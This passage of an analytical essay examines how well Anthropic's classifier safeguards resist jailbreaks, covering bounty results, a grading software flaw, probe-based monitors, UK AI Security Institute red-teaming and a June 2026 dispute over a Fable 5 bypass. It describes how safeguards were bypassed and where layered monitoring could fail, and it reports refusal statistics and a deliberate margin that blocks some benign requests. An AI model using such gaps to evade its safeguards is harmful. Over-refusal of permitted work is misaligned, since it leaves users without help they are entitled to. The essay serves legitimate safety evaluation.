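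None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and nine answered more than six questions. No report answered more than five in full detail. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question and four answered the hardest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably. Many of the highest-scoring reports had exploited the grading, and Sharma and colleagues think the answers in those reports were much less useful than the scores suggest.

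One report seemed to have answered every question because a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier was right to flag the answer, but the application failed to act on the flag. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and few customers would pay for a product that did that. The bounty results are therefore evidence of what a very strict threshold can achieve.

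In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

Attackers found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours against the demonstration and none in 4,720 hours against the prototype. The same underlying rate could produce both results, so they do not show that the demonstration was easier to break. Conditions in the demonstration also favoured the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal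 operation it could update them.

### The automated test

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers with a much lower false positive rate and tested them on thousands of generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. They dropped prompts that failed even against a model without safety training. The remaining prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with only its own safety training, and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals mentioned earlier amounted to about 19 of 5,000 real conversations, too few to be statistically significant.

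The test included techniques that the researchers had left out of the training data, so it measured more than how well the classifiers had memorized known attacks. But nobody adapted the prompts to the finished classifiers. The researchers also chose the blocking thresholds using their jailbreak prompts, which may have made the result look better. The 4.4% is therefore an average over a fixed set of attacks, and the person who broke the demonstration was not limited to that set.

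Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data and compared how many jailbreak attempts each caught at a fixed false positive rate, which the Pythia experiments did not control for. Larger classifiers caught more, as did classifiers trained on more data and, generally, those trained on more kinds of rewriting. The size comparison is the most direct published evidence that size helps a classifier of the kind Anthropic deploys, but the same caution applies to it. Nobody trained a new attack against each size, so the larger classifiers may have had gaps that these prompts did not reach.

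On a random sample of prompts from the bounty, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier added as well. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had let through. The 14% rate was low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get past the system.

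### The 2026 successor

Further testing found attacks that got past the first design, though they made the guarded model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science to measure this loss for two attacks. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing gives 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. The researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce capability less.

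The main change was to replace the input classifier with an "exchange" classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. An answer can look harmless alone but be plainly harmful when read with the request. The researchers then cut the computation in two steps, first by using a smaller classifier to select which exchanges to send to the larger one, and then by replacing the smaller classifier with a probe. The table compares the four systems. Compute is the amount the safeguards add, with the first system set to 100.

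| System | Red-team queries | High-risk attacks found | Added compute | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A probe is a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activations. It computes a score zₜ = w·aₜ + b from the activations aₜ at token t, with w and b learned in training, and converts the score to a probability. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

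The probe must handle harmful answers that begin harmlessly. During training, the researchers average its scores over 16 tokens and weight each token's error in proportion to e^z̄, where z̄ is the averaged score. A token with an average of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with an average of −3. Rating a harmless opening as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the training error, even if the answer later turns harmful, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

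On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, attacks succeeded against the best probe about 1.4% of the time, close to the rate for a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two together did better than either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which is encouraging because a probe reads the guarded model's own activations and might have shared that model's mistakes. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

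Anthropic reports roughly 1% added computation for Claude Opus 4 and a refusal rate of 0.05%, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the version of the earlier design in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that drop did not come from the new architecture, though the saving in computation is much clearer.

The gain in robustness is harder to establish. Testers found one high-risk attack on the final system in 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. If the two systems were equally easy to break and every query were independent, a split at least this favourable to the new system would occur about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 attacks in 993,000 queries, which lowers that probability to about 4%. This supports the exchange classifier, but queries from the same person are far from independent, and the systems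 guarded different models and faced partly different questions.

Four of the 13 attacks on the earlier design got the model to answer every question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The people who found these attacks reported that they took 27 hours on average. One attack on the first exchange classifier achieved this after 100 hours. Participants found no such attack on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours.

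That clean result should be read cautiously, because the bounty measured only what its participants could do for the rewards offered. Participants had also failed to find an attack on the third system that matched an unguarded model on every question. But according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

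### What developers publish

Other companies' classifiers are harder to compare because the companies build and test them differently. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first is a fast classifier that checks whether a text is about biology. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to get harmful answers. Identifying a topic is easier, so a topic classifier should miss less, but it sends all biology questions, including students', to the second stage. The miss rates of the two first stages therefore aren't comparable, and it is more useful to compare the complete systems at the same rate of wrongful blocks.

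Developers describe their tests in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has more safeguards than Mythos in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A tester can therefore run the same attack on both and attribute any difference in results to the safeguards.

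System cards are the developers' own accounts. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared the transparency and verifiability of Anthropic's card with that of four of its predecessors and of cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. The best source for tests by people outside the developer is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that attacks companies' systems with their cooperation.

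### A gap every time, at a rising price

The institute's findings support the claims that testers have always found a way through and that finding one now takes more effort. These two claims need separate evidence.

When the UK government announced the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it wrote that every system tested remained vulnerable to "some form of bypass". *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported the same result. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

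This record is strong evidence about the systems tested, but "some form of bypass" can mean anything from a single harmful answer to a method that works across a whole category. On June 30, 2026, three weeks after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it, although testers had spent thousands of hours looking. The company expected that someone eventually would.

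The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak models for certain kinds of request. Davies says the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. If each figure came from a single search with a constant chance of success per minute, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from about 1.1 to 1,600. It is then fairly certain that the time needed rose, but not by how much. Even 7 hours is less than a day's work for one specialist.

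The rise was also uneven across types of misuse and providers. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took ten minutes. Davies attributes such differences to companies' investment in preventing particular kinds of misuse. Among the latest models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

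General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance across models (R² = 0.097). It also cannot explain the 30-fold gap between topics, because a model has the same general ability whatever the topic of the request. Davies tested guarded models with all their safeguards, so the result does not show how a larger classifier would perform. But it suggests that progress in AI will not make these systems robust unless people work specifically on robustness.

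Hours are an awkward unit for tracking the effort needed to beat a classifier over a longer period. The institute's experts get faster with practice, and an automated method can turn weeks of expert work into a program others can run. The most important measure is the effort required of the next attacker, who may need almost no effort once someone has published a method. The hours are also hard to compare, because the 3,700 in Anthropic's public challenge include everyone who failed, at about 11 hours each, while the institute's seven hours were spent on a search that succeeded.

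### The June 2026 dispute

The difference between a narrow bypass and a universal jailbreak became a political question after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported an early claim that the model's safeguards had been broken, and Anthropic rejected that claim. PBS reported that three days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards that posed a cybersecurity risk.

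The government responded that day with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off all customers. The controls were a sharp change in policy. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an executive order earlier that month had set up testing of advanced models before release, but had kept it voluntary and avoided a licensing system.

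In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could find unaided. The company said that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. It suspected that no provider could yet achieve perfect resistance. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, read the report behind the directive at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid to do so. She described the behaviour as the model "working as intended" for cyberdefence (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison, 2026).

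Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a later review with the government and Amazon, which found that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. These comparisons are good evidence that this bypass gave an attacker little advantage. They do not show that the bypass would have stayed harmless with other requests, which would require testing a wider range of them. The published account also comes mainly from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in the outcome.

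The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only the known technique, much like a test of a retrained KataGo against an old adversary. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests.

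### The safety margin

Anthropic defends Fable partly by having its classifiers block more than the requests it most wants to stop. It divides cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as building ransomware, high-risk work such as developing exploits, low-risk work such as finding flaws that other tools already find, and benign tasks such as debugging. The classifiers should block the first two groups, but as a safety margin they also block a large share of the low-risk group and some benign tasks. If a bypass only produces text inside that margin, the attacker gets something Anthropic would have preferred to allow.

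The margin, like any lower threshold, helps against borderline mistakes but much less against confident ones like KataGo's. A tester would have to record the scores of successful attacks as well as the verdicts to find out how much the margin protects.

Margins also change after release. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. That drop could come from a better classifier, with no loss of protection, or from a more permissive threshold, which would lose some. Only new attacks on the updated system can show which happened, and test results from June don't automatically apply to the system users have in September.

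### What surrounds the classifier

Anthropic combines classifiers with other safeguards. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) had already argued that the company's safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse were adequate as a set. For Fable 5, the company also trains the model to refuse, limits who can use the version with fewer safeguards, and searches past conversations for misuse, in part with the self-assessment method described earlier. It keeps customer data for 30 days to investigate attacks. It also invites outsiders to report bypasses through a HackerOne programme, and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

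Closing accounts after repeated blocks works only while an attacker is still searching for a way past the classifier. Once the attacker finds one, protection depends on offline review, reports from outsiders, and how quickly the provider can retrain the classifier.

Suppose an attacker with a working method needs 50 answers, and offline review has a 5% chance of flagging each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only an 8% chance (0.95^50) of collecting all 50 without being flagged. But if the reviewing model misclassifies the same kind of text as the classifier, it may flag none of them. An overnight review is also too late to stop someone who collects all 50 answers in an afternoon.

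Retraining also takes time. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier nineteen days after the order against it, but some of that time went on negotiations, so Anthropic may be able to retrain faster. The model was offline for the whole period. In normal operation it would stay online, and an attacker could keep using the method until the fix was ready.

### Judging the system as a whole

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have drafted a scale for rating how severe a bypass is in cybersecurity, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It adds up scores on four questions: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. If the gain over existing tools is zero, the rating is zero regardless of the other scores. Reviewers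 can raise the total but not lower it.

The scale would have given both sides in June something more precise to argue about than whether a jailbreak existed. But its ratings depend on what else is available, because it measures how much risk a jailbreak adds to the world. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model discovers Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The rating would have been high before the flaw was published, but it would be zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, a bypass would be rated less severe whenever a competitor releases a stronger model with weaker safeguards, even though the classifier has the same gap as before. The scale is therefore a poor measure of whether classifiers are improving.

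Its treatment of secrecy is also debatable. A technique scores zero for how easily others could obtain it if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That score is reasonable if nobody else has found the technique, but the provider usually cannot know whether anyone has.

For weapons that take many steps to make, partial protection may still be valuable. Sharma and colleagues consider an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a rate based on their most successful participant, and otherwise gets partial information. If every step required a detailed answer and the outcomes were independent, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A real attacker's chance would be higher, because they could retry the missing steps or look them up elsewhere. The outcomes also wouldn't be independent if the attacker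 had a universal jailbreak, since a method that works for one step will probably work for the rest.

The most informative test of a whole system would start with a bypass already known to work, which is where most red-teaming stops. The provider could give the bypass to a trusted team without telling anyone in the monitoring group, then count how many useful answers the team collects before the system stops them. Repeating the test with different kinds of bypass would show whether the later layers catch what the classifier misses or share its blind spots.
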